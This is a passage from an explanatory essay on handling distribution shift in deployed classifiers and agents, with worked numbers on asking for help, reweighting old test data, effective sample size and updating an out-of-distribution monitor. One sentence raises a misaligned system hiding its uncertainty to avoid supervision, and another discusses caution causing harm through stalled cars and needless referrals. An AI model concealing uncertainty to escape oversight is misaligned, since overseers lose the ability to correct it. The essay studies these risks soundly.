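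Some theoretical work supports this. Researchers have proved that, under certain assumptions, a system that asks a mentor for help can eventually perform about as well as the mentor while asking less and less often, even when some errors are irreversible. The guarantee is about long-run performance, but a hospital also needs to know how many questions the system will ask in its first month.

The experiments suggest that recognising an unfamiliar situation is harder than responding to it. In the video game CoinRun, the coin was always by the right-hand wall during training, so an agent could learn to run to the wall instead of the coin. Elaborate out-of-distribution detectors were poor at noticing when the coin had moved. A simple rule of asking for help after a long time on a level did better. In another experiment, researchers told language-model agents that they could quit a task and should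 do so if they couldn't rule out harm. The agents' safety ratings rose by 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 3, while their helpfulness ratings fell by only 0.03.

One objection to systems that ask people for help is that people can answer only so many requests. Supporters reply that nobody should deploy a system in a high-stakes setting without being able to supervise it at least partly. They accept that companies under commercial pressure may do so anyway, so they also study systems that fall back on a safe action without help.

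Another objection is that caution can do harm, as with Waymo's stalled cars and the possibly needless referrals from the eye clinics in Thailand. McAllister and colleagues therefore judge a robot by the share of impending crashes it avoids and the share of time it can keep driving itself. I find the case for caution convincing when there is a safe fallback and people can respond in time, but weaker when waiting is dangerous.

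A misaligned system might also hide its uncertainty to avoid supervision. Supporters of the approach acknowledge this. They want to train systems to be uncertain about what people want, so that asking helps the systems find out, and they don't offer the approach as a way to catch misaligned systems after deployment.

### Narrowing the permitted use

The clinic could stop accepting phone photographs, but it would have to turn away 60% of uploads or send them all to dermatologists. Stopping may be right for a few weeks while the developer collects better data.

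A direct check is better than a general detector for a known problem. Software can read the sampling rate of a brain recording from the file, and an app can ask whether the patient is under 18. The developer can then keep the detector for problems nobody anticipated.

### Reweighting old data

If the old test set holds 950 clinic photographs and 50 phone photographs, the developer can estimate the new error rate without new labels by using the weights already calculated, 0.42 for each clinic photograph and 12 for each phone photograph.

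The estimate is less precise than a test on 1,000 photographs suggests, because the 50 from phones carry 60% of the weight. A common measure of the loss is the effective sample size,

(Σ w)² / Σ w²

where w is the weight of each photograph. Here it is 1,000² / (950 × 0.42² + 50 × 12²), or about 136. For this purpose the 1,000 old photographs are worth roughly as much as 136 from the new mix.

| Old test set | Effective sample size for the new mix |
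|---|---|
| 950 clinic, 50 phone | 136 |
| 10,950 clinic, 50 phone | 139 |
| 950 clinic, 100 phone | 265 |

Adding 10,000 clinic photographs hardly helps, while adding 50 phone photographs nearly doubles the effective size.

When the groups have no labels, the classifier that distinguishes old inputs from new can provide the weights. If it was trained on equal numbers of both and gives a photograph a probability c of being new, the weight is c / (1 − c). A well-trained classifier would give phone photographs c = 0.60 / 0.65 = 0.923, which gives the same weight of 12. If the classifier is badly calibrated, the weights will be wrong.

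Reweighting cannot make up for an input type that is absent from the old data, such as children's moles, because the formula would divide by zero. It also only works if old and new phone photographs are alike, which they are not if new phones sharpen edges automatically.

### Collecting new data

A random sample of 200 new photographs would estimate the average error better than reweighting all 1,000 old ones. Its standard error would be about 2.4 percentage points, compared with 3.4 for the reweighted estimate. The sample would also reflect new phones and any other change the developer hasn't noticed. It would include children's moles in their real proportion, but at 1% there would be only about two.

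Rare types are easier to find among the photographs the detector flags than in a random sample. In the base-rate example, 590 flagged photographs include 95 foreign ones, while 590 random photographs include about six. But the flagged photographs can't be used to estimate the average error, because they were flagged for being unusual. The developer needs to label some photographs from each source and should keep the two sets separate.

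### Rewriting the definition

After checking the new inputs, the developer can decide that some belong in the definition. Feng and colleagues added 20 harmless Swahili conversations to the data that the Mahalanobis detector treats as familiar. The false alarm rate on Swahili fell from 98.4% to 7.6%, and the monitor still caught 44.8% of the unfamiliar misbehaviour.

This was an easy case, because the conversations were translations of conversations already known to be safe. Real traffic needs checking before it is added to the familiar data, because adding a foreign input makes the detector accept others like it. If an engineer adds every flagged photograph to stop the alarms, photographs of moles darkened with eyebrow pencil will become part of the definition even though no one has decided how the classifier should handle them.

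For the skin classifier, the new definition might put the phone share at between 50% and 70% and require a dermatologist to assess children's moles. The developer then has to draw a new test set and new target inputs for any probe that uses EPIG, and set a new threshold for the detector, because all three came from the old definition. It also makes sense to keep the old definition and its forecast, with the date and reason for the change. Otherwise a later reader would see a forecast that matches the results without knowing that the developer had revised it after seeing them.
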